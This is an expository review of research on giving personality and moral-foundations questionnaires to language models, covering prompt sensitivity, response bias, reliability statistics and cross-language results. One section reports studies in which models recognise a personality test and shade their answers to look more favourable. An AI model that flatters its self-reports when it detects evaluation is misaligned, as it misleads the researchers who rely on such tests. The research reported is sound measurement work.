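Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested how the earlier part of a conversation affects a model's answers. They used the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. Each model answered the 71 items in 250 random orders at temperature zero, which should have removed almost all randomness in word choice. The answer to an item still depended on what had come before it. Larger models varied less, but even in those with over 400 billion parameters, answers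 to single items had standard deviations (a measure of the typical distance from the average) above 0.3 points on the five-point scale. A trait score on these questionnaires averages about nine items, so it varies less than single answers do if the items shift independently.

Tosato and colleagues also compared continuing conversations with fresh ones, using reworded items. When earlier answers remained in the conversation, responses varied much more for nineteen models with fewer than 50 billion parameters but less for the four larger models. Four models are not many to generalise from, and large models may simply be good at staying consistent with earlier answers in the same conversation. Their scores could still differ in the next conversation.

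Unrelated conversation can also affect a model's answers. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) gave a values questionnaire to models playing fictional characters or real people, after conversations on various topics. The characters' rank order on each value was less stable than that of human respondents, even though the comparison favoured the models. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and answer a questionnaire about eating. Over 50 separate runs of the same prompt, the scores of five of the six models varied by only 2–4% of their average. But when the researchers added nine neutral exchanges to the conversation, the scores of four of the five models tested this way rose as the conversation went on.

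A steady score doesn't guarantee steady behaviour either. In *Stable Personas* (2026), self-reports from models playing the most pronounced personas rose by an average of 0.20 points between the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation. Observer ratings of the same personas fell by 2.7 to 4 points, depending on the persona prompt's format, which means the models showed less and less of the assigned character while their self-reports still matched it.

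### Wording, labels and order

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unsampled Truth* that the instructions around an item, which ought to be neutral, often affect the answer more than the item's own wording. They tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using five personas. They wrote five descriptions of each persona with the same meaning and combined these with five versions of the instructions, five wordings of each item and five sets of option labels (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e and x1–x5), giving 3,125 prompts per item. Only the change of persona ought to affect the answer.

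For each prompt, Schwager and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave to each option. They compared prompts by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one set of probabilities into the other. If the model puts all the probability on "agree" under one prompt and splits it evenly between "agree" and "neutral" under another, half the probability has to move one step, so the distance is 0.5. On the Big Five Inventory, prompts that meant the same thing differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 steps, depending on the model. Changing the instructions or option labels usually caused larger shifts than rewording the item or the persona. Even in the 14-billion-parameter models, the four supposedly irrelevant components explained more of the variation on some items than the persona did.

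How worrying this is depends on the personas. One was a 28-year-old who likes street photography and yoga and puts off looking at her finances, which tells a model little about whether she is anxious or quarrelsome. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that personas with explicit traits would have shifted the answers more and made the irrelevant share smaller. They also did not test large commercial models. A model that hardly reacts to a change of wording may be failing to process it. For example, the smallest Llama model barely responded to some parts of the prompt, including the persona it was meant to play.

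This may be why paraphrasing had a clearer effect on large models in the study by Tosato and colleagues, who wrote 100 rewordings of each item. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, the rewordings added to the variation that item order had already caused, but they made no significant difference in the smaller models. Adapting the items to language models, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", left the answers about as variable as before. It may still give an item a clearer meaning for a model.

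The order of the answer options can change a model's answers. ELLIS's *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs*, a project summary from a European network of AI researchers, reports that the order and labels of the options influenced 43 models answering a US census survey, for example by drawing them towards the option labelled "A". Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, then found a preference for the last option in all nine models they tested. They asked each model 62 questions from the World Values Survey, 25 times per version. When they reversed the options, Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. The two projects used different surveys and labels, so no single correction for position will suit every test. On a scale that runs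 from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", a preference for the last option will look like agreement with every statement.

Rupprecht and colleagues found that larger models were more robust to changes in the prompt. After such a change, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often reproduced their original distribution of answers exactly for over half the questions, while a Llama model with one billion parameters did so for fewer than 5% on average. Reversing the options and paraphrasing the question at the same time reduced this consistency the most in nearly every model. Long scales also made answers less stable, and on eleven-point scales all the models except the smallest favoured the middle options.

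### Getting an answer out of the model

*QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, supports three ways of getting an answer to an item with fixed options. The researcher can read the probabilities the model assigns to the option labels as its next token (a word or part of a word), make the model write one of the permitted options, or let it write freely and have a program classify the text.

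*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight variants of these methods on ten open models, collecting 32 million answers. The models had to predict how particular Americans and Germans had answered political surveys. Ahnert and colleagues also checked whether a prediction stayed the same when they reversed the order of the options or replaced the options' full text with letters. The table shows the agreement for some of the methods, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

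| Method | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | .23 | .27 |
| Probabilities after "My answer is" | .24 | .32 |
| Model must write one permitted option | .49 | .74 |
| Model reasons, then writes one option | .48 | .69 |
| Free text, classified afterwards | .54 | .76 |

Ahnert and colleagues advise against reading a model's answers from token probabilities, partly because the most probable first token may belong to an opening phrase and reveal little about the answer that would follow. Token probabilities also matched the human answers less well, though Ahnert and colleagues caution that their results come from models imitating survey respondents and may not apply to other uses. Still, Schwager and colleagues used token probabilities and consider them the standard method in psychological testing of models,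 so some of the instability in this literature may come from how researchers read the answers.

Tosato and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of several models, including Claude and DeepSeek, and found that answers varied more between runs when the models reasoned first. Yet many of the models gave each individual answer with higher probability. Tosato and colleagues suggest that the model constructs a different justification each time and then answers in line with it. A reasoning model's answers in a single run can therefore look confident but poorly predict its answers in the next.

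Temperature seems to matter less than wording. Ahnert and colleagues found no clear pattern when they compared the default temperature with always taking the most likely token. Repeating the same prompt at a temperature above zero makes the average answer more precise. If an answer has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the average of 25 runs has a standard error of 0.1, and the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 0.05. But this precision applies only to that prompt. If new option labels would shift the answer by half a point, repeating the prompt with the old labels will not reveal it, so it is better to use 25 runs to test 25 combinations of wording, labels and order.

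A model may decline to answer. Tosato and colleagues discarded any run with an invalid answer, but this removed at most 0.35% of runs because they told models to reply with a single digit. Rupprecht and colleagues told models that they had to pick an option, because valid answers were rare otherwise. When they removed the "don't know" option, some of the smaller models shifted towards the middle of the scale, so some of those middle answers may really be refusals.

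Refusals are even harder to see in token probabilities. In most of the models that Schwager and colleagues tested, 10–15% of the probability at the answer position was on tokens that were not answer options, and in two Ministral models over 30% was. Researchers usually drop this part and rescale the rest to 100%. On tests of morality and social bias, refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly across items. A model will probably refuse a crude statement about an ethnic group more readily than a mild one, and if the researcher averages the remaining answers, the score reflects the mildest items.

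### Separating response bias from the trait

Careful administration can reduce the influence of any one label or phrase, but it doesn't remove a general preference for one end of the scale. Meyer and colleagues measured that preference directly in 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten commercial models. Besides the 300-item personality inventory, they gave the models 24 measures of risk-taking that 1,507 people had completed earlier. Some were questionnaires and others were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. In the main analysis, they presented each item in a new conversation at temperature zero.

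Meyer and colleagues describe an answer as

answer = m + k(trait − m) + b + noise.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The keying k is +1 for a forward item, which a person high on the trait would accept, and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is positive for a respondent who leans towards the upper end of the scale whatever the item is about. For forward items, the average answer comes to trait + b. For reverse-keyed items it comes to 2m − trait + b, with the answers left as given. The trait pushes the two averages apart and the response bias moves them together, so one can solve for both:

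trait = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) ÷ 2

b = (forward mean + reverse mean) ÷ 2 − m.

Suppose that a model's answers on a five-point agreeableness scale average 4.2 for the forward items and 3.8 for the reverse-keyed items, so it agrees that it is kind and agrees nearly as strongly that it is cold. The trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8) ÷ 2 = 3.2, close to neutral, and the response bias is (4.2 + 3.8) ÷ 2 − 3 = 1.0, a full point towards agreement. The same model can appear warm, neutral or cold depending on which items the test includes. Using only the forward items gives a score of 4.2, and using only the reverse-keyed items gives 6 − 3.8 = 2.2. With equal numbers of both, the response bias cancels and the score is 3.2, but with three forward items to every reverse-keyed one it is 3.7.

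The formulas also imply that forward and reverse means will correlate negatively across respondents who differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and positively across respondents who differ mainly in response bias. The table gives the results for the personality inventory.

| Trait | Correlation across 20,993 people | Correlation across 56 models |
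|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 |

Under the statistical model, the share of variation due to response bias is (1 + correlation) ÷ 2. For neuroticism, this share is 9% in people and 84% in language models. Across the five traits, response bias accounts for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% between language models.

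Five of the models each gave the same number for every item. Leaving these models out lowered the correlations, but all five correlations stayed positive, between +.55 and +.74. Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which models may misread, so Meyer and colleagues repeated the calculation without the negated items, and the results hardly changed. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so a general habit of pleasing the user can't easily explain the bias.

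Among the open models, response bias declined only slightly with size, and the decline was not statistically significant for any of the five traits. The commercial models did better, with a typical response bias about the same as a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about double a typical person's on openness and extraversion. On the measures with enough items of both kinds, the commercial models' profiles, including those of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, still changed noticeably depending on which kind Meyer and colleagues used.

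The percentages describe how these 56 models, most of them small by current standards, differ from one another. They do not show that 81–90% of any one model's answer is response bias. If all the models had similar levels of a trait, the trait would account for little of the variation even if response bias were modest. Meyer and colleagues note that they tested only models already trained to follow instructions, and only on personality and risk, so the findings may not hold for tests of morality. They also note that their equation has no term for a habit of choosing middle or extreme answers, that ten commercial models are too few to support separate conclusions about that group, and that many items presuppose a body or a will. The results therefore leave open whether models lack stable dispositions or have some that human questionnaires miss.

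### Why consistent answers prove little

Researchers often defend a test by reporting a high Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how consistently its items correlate with one another. Meyer and colleagues found that in language models, alpha depends almost entirely on how the test is built. They compared 29 measures, five from the personality inventory and 24 on risk. In the models, a measure's share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation among its items, compared with −.41 in people. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas ran from .85 to .96, which psychologists normally consider good to excellent. On balanced measures, the items hardly correlated and alpha was negative.

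An invented case shows how this can happen. Imagine a group of models that do not differ in a trait at all, only in response bias, which has a variance of 0.6 across the group. Each answer also contains noise with a variance of 0.4, so every item has a variance of 1. On a test of ten forward items, each pair of items correlates at .6 because both contain the same response bias, and alpha is .94. Now replace five of the items with reverse-keyed ones and subtract those answers from six, as the scoring rule requires. The response bias raises five of the item scores and lowers the other five, so it disappears from the total. Only the noise remains, and the total has a variance of 10 × 0.4 = 4, while the item variances still add up to 10. The formula gives

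α = 10/9 × (1 − 10/4) ≈ −1.67.

The models are equally consistent in both tests, but their response bias counted as agreement among the items only in the first. Cronbach's alpha can't distinguish a shared trait from a shared habit of answering unless the two push answers to some items in opposite directions. For the same reason, a common factor among forward-scored items is no better evidence of a shared trait.

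The pattern does not seem to depend on how the test is given. Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis with fresh and running conversations, with written answers and token probabilities, and with the answer scale reversed. The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95 in all ten conditions. Reversing the scale for every item at once does not separate the trait from the response bias. Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing it for half the items might, and that would take much less work than writing new items, but nobody has tested it yet.

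### The validity scales of the Minnesota inventory

Some people answer questionnaires carelessly or dishonestly, so Hathaway's Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) includes scales that measure how someone answers. The second edition has 567 true-or-false statements. Its Lie scale (L) consists of claims to small virtues that hardly anyone could honestly make. Infrequency (F) counts answers that few people give, and Defensiveness (K) measures subtler reluctance to admit to problems. Two more scales use pairs of items. VRIN counts contradictory answers, which suggest random answering. TRIN measures a tendency to mark two contradictory statements both "true" or both "false". If one of these scores is too high, the examiner does not interpret the rest of the profile.

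*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva et al., 2025) applied the MMPI to language models. It used 100 short character descriptions, adding sentences designed to reduce a given problem, such as depression or obsessiveness, or to raise it mildly or strongly. The model then completed a sentence in which the character reports having answered "true" or "false" to a statement. The study excluded Falcon-7B Instruct because it answered "true" 96% of the time and failed the check on TRIN, a scale that detects answering "true" or "false" regardless of content. Most of the other models had alphas around .8, which means their answers were about as internally consistent as people's. Results were untrustworthy where VRIN, which measures inconsistent answers to related statements, exceeded the cut-off used for people. In large instruction-trained models, the sentences meant to raise a problem strongly moved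 the score in the intended direction in 98–100% of cases. *MindShift* concludes that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing personality in language models.

As in the persona study by Serapio-García and colleagues, the scores measure how well a model follows a character description and do not establish that the model has its own level of depression or cynicism.

The validity scales are still a useful precaution because they detect models whose answers are worthless, but they are less likely to detect a moderate response bias. A model that answers "true" somewhat too often can stay under the TRIN cut-off and still score too high on any scale where "true" is usually the symptomatic answer. VRIN does not help, because such a model may answer consistently.

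A validity scale may also measure something different in a model than in a person. In MindShift, models with higher K scores wrote longer answers to general-knowledge and reasoning questions, with correlations of .74 and .81 on two question sets. Models with low K scores gave only the answer, while those with high scores tended to explain their reasoning too. The longer answers might be a form of defensiveness, but they could just as well come from a chatty style that a developer trained into the model.

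### Flattering answers

Social desirability is the tendency to present oneself in a way that others will approve of. Psychologists have measured it since the 1950s, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes the scales they use, such as the Marlowe-Crowne scale of 1960. These scales contain statements like "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", and people who agree with many of them are probably describing themselves too favorably.

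Social desirability bias needs separate treatment because Meyer and colleagues' method cannot detect it. Suppose a model with a neutral level of agreeableness, 3.0, makes itself look 0.8 points better on every item. It will average 3.8 on the forward items and 2.2 on the reverse-keyed ones, since it denies being cold as readily as it claims to be kind. The formulas then give a trait score of 3.8 and a response bias of zero. Balanced keying removes a preference for one end of the scale, but not this bias, which raises forward scores and lowers reverse-keyed ones just as a real trait would.

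Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, detected socially desirable answers by varying how much the models could infer about the test. They gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, each batch in a new conversation. As the batches grew, GPT-4's personality profile became more socially desirable.

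| Trait | GPT-4, one item at a time | GPT-4, 20 items at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. All the models showed the effect, and it tended to be stronger in the newer and larger ones. Going from one item to ten shifted Llama 3 by 0.98 standard deviations and Llama 2 by 0.18.

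Salecha and colleagues argue that the models recognise the personality test and adjust their answers. Shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. Larger batches could also shift the scores by giving a model more text to be consistent with. But when Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test, its scores moved about as far with a single item as they otherwise did with five. Instructions like those Tosato and colleagues used, which begin by telling the model that it is taking part in a psychological evaluation, may therefore make its profile more flattering before it has read an item.

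A tendency to agree with items cannot by itself explain the result. If it did, GPT-4 would have looked worse as the batches grew when every item was reverse-keyed. It still looked better, but by 0.54 standard deviations instead of about 1.2. It is unclear why the effect halved. Agreement may have contributed to the original result, or the negations in the reversed items may have made the flattering answer harder to find. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and varying the temperature from 0 to 1.2 made little difference.

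Later work has looked for a question format that makes self-flattering answers harder to give. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play 50 personas with known Big Five profiles. The models answered as each persona twice, once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, every model's answers were more favorable on all five traits when it was told to impress, and all 45 differences were statistically significant. The shifts were about as large as those of people told to fake their answers.

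Okada and colleagues then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair came from different traits, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated them almost equally desirable. For instance, a statement about finishing what one starts might be paired with one about enjoying new ideas, since neither makes a clearly better impression. The model had to choose which statement fitted better and indicate by how much. Only four of the 45 differences remained significant.

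The format has drawbacks. Every point for one trait is a point lost for another, so a simple count of choices would give the same result for a respondent high on everything and one low on everything. Okada and colleagues therefore needed a statistical model that estimates how strongly each statement appeals to the respondent. The scores also matched the assigned profiles less closely than ratings did, though most correlations stayed above .50. Part of that loss may reflect the use of 30 answers per persona instead of 60. The experiment also shows only how far models can distort each format when told to, whereas Salecha and colleagues observed flattering answers that nobody had requested.

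Matching is also easier for personality than it would be for prejudice or morality. Diligence and curiosity are both admirable, so a test author can ask respondents to choose between them. On a sexism scale, nearly every item has one respectable answer, and a model that can identify that answer can give it every time.

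## Measuring moral values with questionnaires

Researchers have given many language models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It has items on compassion, which nearly everyone approves of, and on chastity and obedience, which decent people disagree about. The questionnaire is based on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. According to the theory, people everywhere have several kinds of quick moral intuition, and cultures develop them to different degrees.

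The five original foundations are care (protecting the vulnerable), fairness (justice and honest dealing), loyalty (to one's group), authority (respect for rank and tradition) and purity, sometimes called sanctity (avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination). Researchers call care and fairness the individualising foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three the binding foundations because they hold groups together. In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives score higher on the binding foundations.

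Some psychologists reject the separate moral foundations that the Moral Foundations Questionnaire is built on. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that people condemn an act because they see harm in it, even when the act looks merely disgusting or disloyal. If they are right, the questionnaire's separate scores describe different topics of moral concern, not separate sources of moral judgement.

### Two versions

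The first version, the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* of Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), has 30 scored items. For half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). For the other half, they rate their agreement with a statement, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each foundation has three items of each kind, and the six answers add up to a score from 0 to 30. Two extra items catch inattentive respondents. In one of them, respondents rate how relevant it is whether someone was good at maths.

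Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports similar averages for 1,282 Norwegians, which come to 20.7 for care, 21.0 for fairness, 15.6 for loyalty and 16.0 for authority on the same scale. Cronbach's alpha for these four foundations was only .62 to .71, so answers to the items within each foundation are not very consistent with one another.

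In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) replaced the questionnaire with a second version, partly because the first had worked poorly outside Western countries. They also thought "fairness" combined two separate ideas, equal shares for all and rewards in proportion to merit. They wrote 116 new statements and cut them to 36 using data from 25 populations. The second version measures care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and the score for each value is the average of six answers. Across 19 nations, equality and proportionality correlated at only .21 on average, which supports separating them.

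| Foundation | Item from the first version | Item from the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Whether or not someone suffered emotionally | We should all care for people who are in emotional pain |
| Fairness | Whether or not someone acted unfairly | (split into the next two) |
| Equality | (none) | Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income |
| Proportionality | (none) | I think people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute |
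| Loyalty | I am proud of my country's history | Everyone should love their own community |
| Authority | Respect for authority is something all children need to learn | I think obedience to parents is an important virtue |
| Purity | Whether or not someone did something disgusting | I believe chastity is an important virtue |

Papers on language models sometimes list the wrong moral foundations. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) names fairness and liberty among the six foundations in the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has neither. Liberty belongs to a separate set of short moral scenarios that some researchers use alongside the questionnaire.

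Some items also presuppose a human respondent, such as the one about pride in one's country's history.

### No reverse-keyed items

Neither version contains reverse-keyed items, so a model's response bias directly affects every foundation score. Comparisons between foundations are less affected. If a model's true levels are 3.0 for care and 2.0 for purity, and response bias raises its answers by 0.8 points, it will score 3.8 and 2.8, but the difference of 1.0 will still be correct.

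The differences between a model's foundation scores are therefore more trustworthy than their overall level. In the first version of the questionnaire, this holds even if a model inflates its relevance ratings but not its agreement ratings, because each foundation has three items of each type. It no longer holds when answers reach the top of the scale, or when a bias towards socially desirable answers raises care scores more than purity scores.

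The problem exists in people too. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, found a general factor running through people's answers to the first version, which may be partly a tendency to agree. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed answers from 464,229 people and got a much better statistical fit once they allowed for the difference between relevance and agreement items. So some of what people's answers have in common comes from the format. The maths item, which researchers normally drop before scoring, would be a simple check on models, because one that rates mathematical skill as morally relevant is probably rating everything too high.

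### Profiles of recent models

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave the first version to 15 models from six developers. They asked every question ten times without a persona, each time in a separate prompt. The table shows some of the models' average answers on a scale of 0 to 5, with the American totals divided by six for comparison.

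| Respondent | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politically moderate Americans | 3.37 | 3.42 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.10 |
| Average of the 15 models | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 2.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.35 | 4.97 | 2.82 | 2.90 | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
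| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 |
| Grok 4 | 3.97 | 4.32 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 1.27 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.12 | 4.83 | 3.37 | 2.93 | 2.28 |

On average, the models differ from moderate Americans mainly by scoring higher on care and fairness. They score only 0.14 to 0.20 points lower on the binding foundations. The small, older models that Pellert and colleagues tested scored above moderate Americans on all three binding foundations, so that result does not hold for these assistants.

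A uniform response bias cannot affect the gap between care and purity, which is 1.27 points in the Americans and 2.16 in the average model. The gap is 3.27 in GPT-4.1 but only 0.33 in GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in the same series. Nano's small gap could mean that it values purity highly, or that it distinguishes poorly between items and agrees with most of them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's care score of 2.00 is far below every other model's, but the standard error reported for its fairness score casts doubt on the model's results. That standard error is 1.00, and ten complete runs on a scale from 0 to 5 cannot produce one above about 0.83. Missing answers or a different method of calculation could explain the discrepancy. Either way, the low care score is weak evidence that this model gives less weight to suffering than the others do.

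### Principles and cases

The questionnaire mostly measures abstract principles. A respondent can rate loyalty as very relevant and still see nothing wrong with an employee who mocks his own company in front of competitors. That example comes from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios that Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate 116 of these scenarios from 0 to 4 for how wrong the act was. He compared their ratings with those of the nationally representative American sample that Clifford's team had surveyed.

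The models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less severely. The largest gap was on loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. A general tendency to judge harshly cannot explain the pattern, because models from every developer except xAI and Meta gave ratings of about zero to scenarios that only breached convention, such as using an old rotary phone.

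In 2023 and 2024, Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues compared GPT-3 and PaLM with people from different cultural backgrounds and found that larger models matched human moral and political values more closely. Kirgis found the opposite among newer models, with almost every developer's more capable models further from the human average. The two studies used different tests and human samples, so comparing them does not show exactly when the trend reversed. A single human sample collected a decade earlier is also weak evidence of how far models are from Americans today.

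In 2024, José Luiz Nunes and colleagues gave models both the questionnaire and the vignettes and found significant inconsistencies between the two. They asked whether the models were moral hypocrites. The more recent results agree better, at least on average, since models score higher than the American samples on care and fairness in both formats. But these averages don't settle the question, because the model that endorses care most strongly on the questionnaire may not be the one that judges cruelty most harshly in the vignettes.

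### How far personas move the scores

A model's profile without a persona describes only one way of using it. Costa and colleagues also had each model answer the questionnaire as 100 different characters, ten times per item, at a temperature of 0.1. They defined two measures:

moral robustness R = 1 ÷ (average of σ over all personas and items)

moral susceptibility S = average of τ over all items.

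Here σ is the standard deviation of a model's repeated answers to one item while it plays one persona, and τ is the standard deviation of the 100 persona averages, each taken over ten answers. Robustness is therefore high when a model answers consistently as the same persona, and susceptibility is high when its answers vary between personas.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the same character repeatedly, its answers typically vary by 0.009 points, which gives it a robustness of 108. Grok 4's answers vary by 0.30 points, for a robustness of 3.3. Yet changing the character shifts both models' answers by about three-quarters of a point, with susceptibilities of 0.75 for Claude and 0.77 for Grok. Across all 15 models, robustness varied 33-fold, while susceptibility ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04.

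One persona raised the models' average purity score from 1.95 to 4.40 and their average authority score from 2.55 to 4.58. Another lowered purity to 1.02 and care to 2.91. Without a persona, the 15 models' purity scores ranged from 0.83 to 3.52, so adding a persona can change a purity score about as much as switching models.

"Robustness" is too strong a name for this measure, R. It depends heavily on temperature, and as temperature approaches zero, every model's answers become identical and R grows without limit. R is also based on repeating the same prompt, so it does not measure whether answers change with the wording or option order.

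Costa and colleagues attribute robustness to the training that turns a model into an assistant, because the developer accounts for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness. They attribute susceptibility to the earlier training on large amounts of text, because susceptibility differs little between developers. The argument about susceptibility is plausible, but the one about robustness is incomplete. Developers also differ in the texts they train on and in their model designs, so a difference in robustness between developers doesn't show which stage produced it.

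### Languages and countries

People's answers to the second version vary widely between countries. Atari and colleagues collected about 200 responses in each of 19 nations. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the same questionnaire to four models in eight languages, 100 times per language. She counted English, French, Spanish and Russian as Western and Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese as non-Western. The table compares four of the national samples with Llama 3.1 8B.

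| Respondent | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| People in Nigeria | 4.32 | 2.90 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 |
| People in Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| People in Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Western languages | 4.04 | 2.42 | 3.54 | 3.36 | 3.43 | 2.79 |
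| Llama 3.1 8B, non-Western languages | 3.59 | 2.19 | 3.08 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.60 |

Llama 3.1 and the other open model, Mistral NeMo, scored lower on all six foundations in the non-Western languages. Human scores, by contrast, tend to be higher in nations that are culturally further from the United States, especially on purity. Aksoy suggests that the models absorbed different morals from different languages or had too little text in some of them. But scores could also fall on every foundation if the models chose lower options in Arabic or Japanese regardless of the item. Without reverse-keyed items, the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

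The same doubt applies to people's scores. Japan had the lowest average of the 19 nations on every foundation except purity. Japanese respondents may care less about most moral matters, or they may be more reluctant to choose "describes me extremely well".

Grouping the languages hides much of the human variation. Arabic and Japanese both count as non-Western, but the average purity score is 4.19 in Egypt and 2.63 in Japan. A language also doesn't correspond to a single human profile, since the Irish and Nigerian samples both answered in English. Purity scores need extra care because the purity items worked differently across countries more often than Atari and colleagues considered acceptable.

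OpenAI's models came closer to people in Aksoy's study. Their average loyalty scores, for instance, did not differ significantly from those of 600 people who had answered in six of the languages. But each test pooled the languages, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. The prompts also banned words such as "cannot" and "unfortunately", which probably turned some refusals into ratings. The models are now old, but later work also finds that scores vary with language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found high care scores in most of the six languages it tested, while scores on the other foundations varied. It does not treat the scores as direct evidence of a model's internal moral orientation.

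A researcher can also name a country in the prompt. Münker had six open models answer the second version as a person from each of the 19 nations, 50 times per nation. His conclusion that models flatten moral differences between cultures is too general. It fits Mistral 7B, whose answers differed significantly between nations on only 2 of the 36 items, but Llama 3.1 8B's answers differed on 21 and Qwen 2.5 7B's on 34. A significant difference also shows only that naming the country changed the answer, not that the answer moved closer to what people there believe. Münker reports distances from the human averages, but they cannot be in ordinary scale points, because some exceed four, the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5.

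A developer's home country seems to affect a model's values less than one might expect. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) applied the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the World Values Survey to Chinese models and found that American values persisted in them.

### Moral foundations inside the model

All these studies rely on a model's answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, first released in January 2026) instead examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. The study used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

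Yu and colleagues recorded the models' activations for about 200 short scenarios per moral foundation. They subtracted the average activation for other scenarios from the average for care scenarios to get a "care direction". They then fed the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and measured how far each post's activation pointed in the matching direction. If the direction captures care and not some quirk of the scenarios, activations for posts labelled "care" should point further along it than those for other posts.

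The separation appeared for all five foundations in all seven base models, so the models must have learned these distinctions from text before any training as assistants. It was often modest, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the most favourable layer of each model. Instruction training sharpened the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for purity in Mistral 7B, but weakened it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B.

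While a model answered the second version of the questionnaire, the researchers then added a foundation's direction to its activations or subtracted it. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the direction raised the foundation's score and subtracting it lowered the score, roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. These interventions also shifted answers about general values and political ideology.

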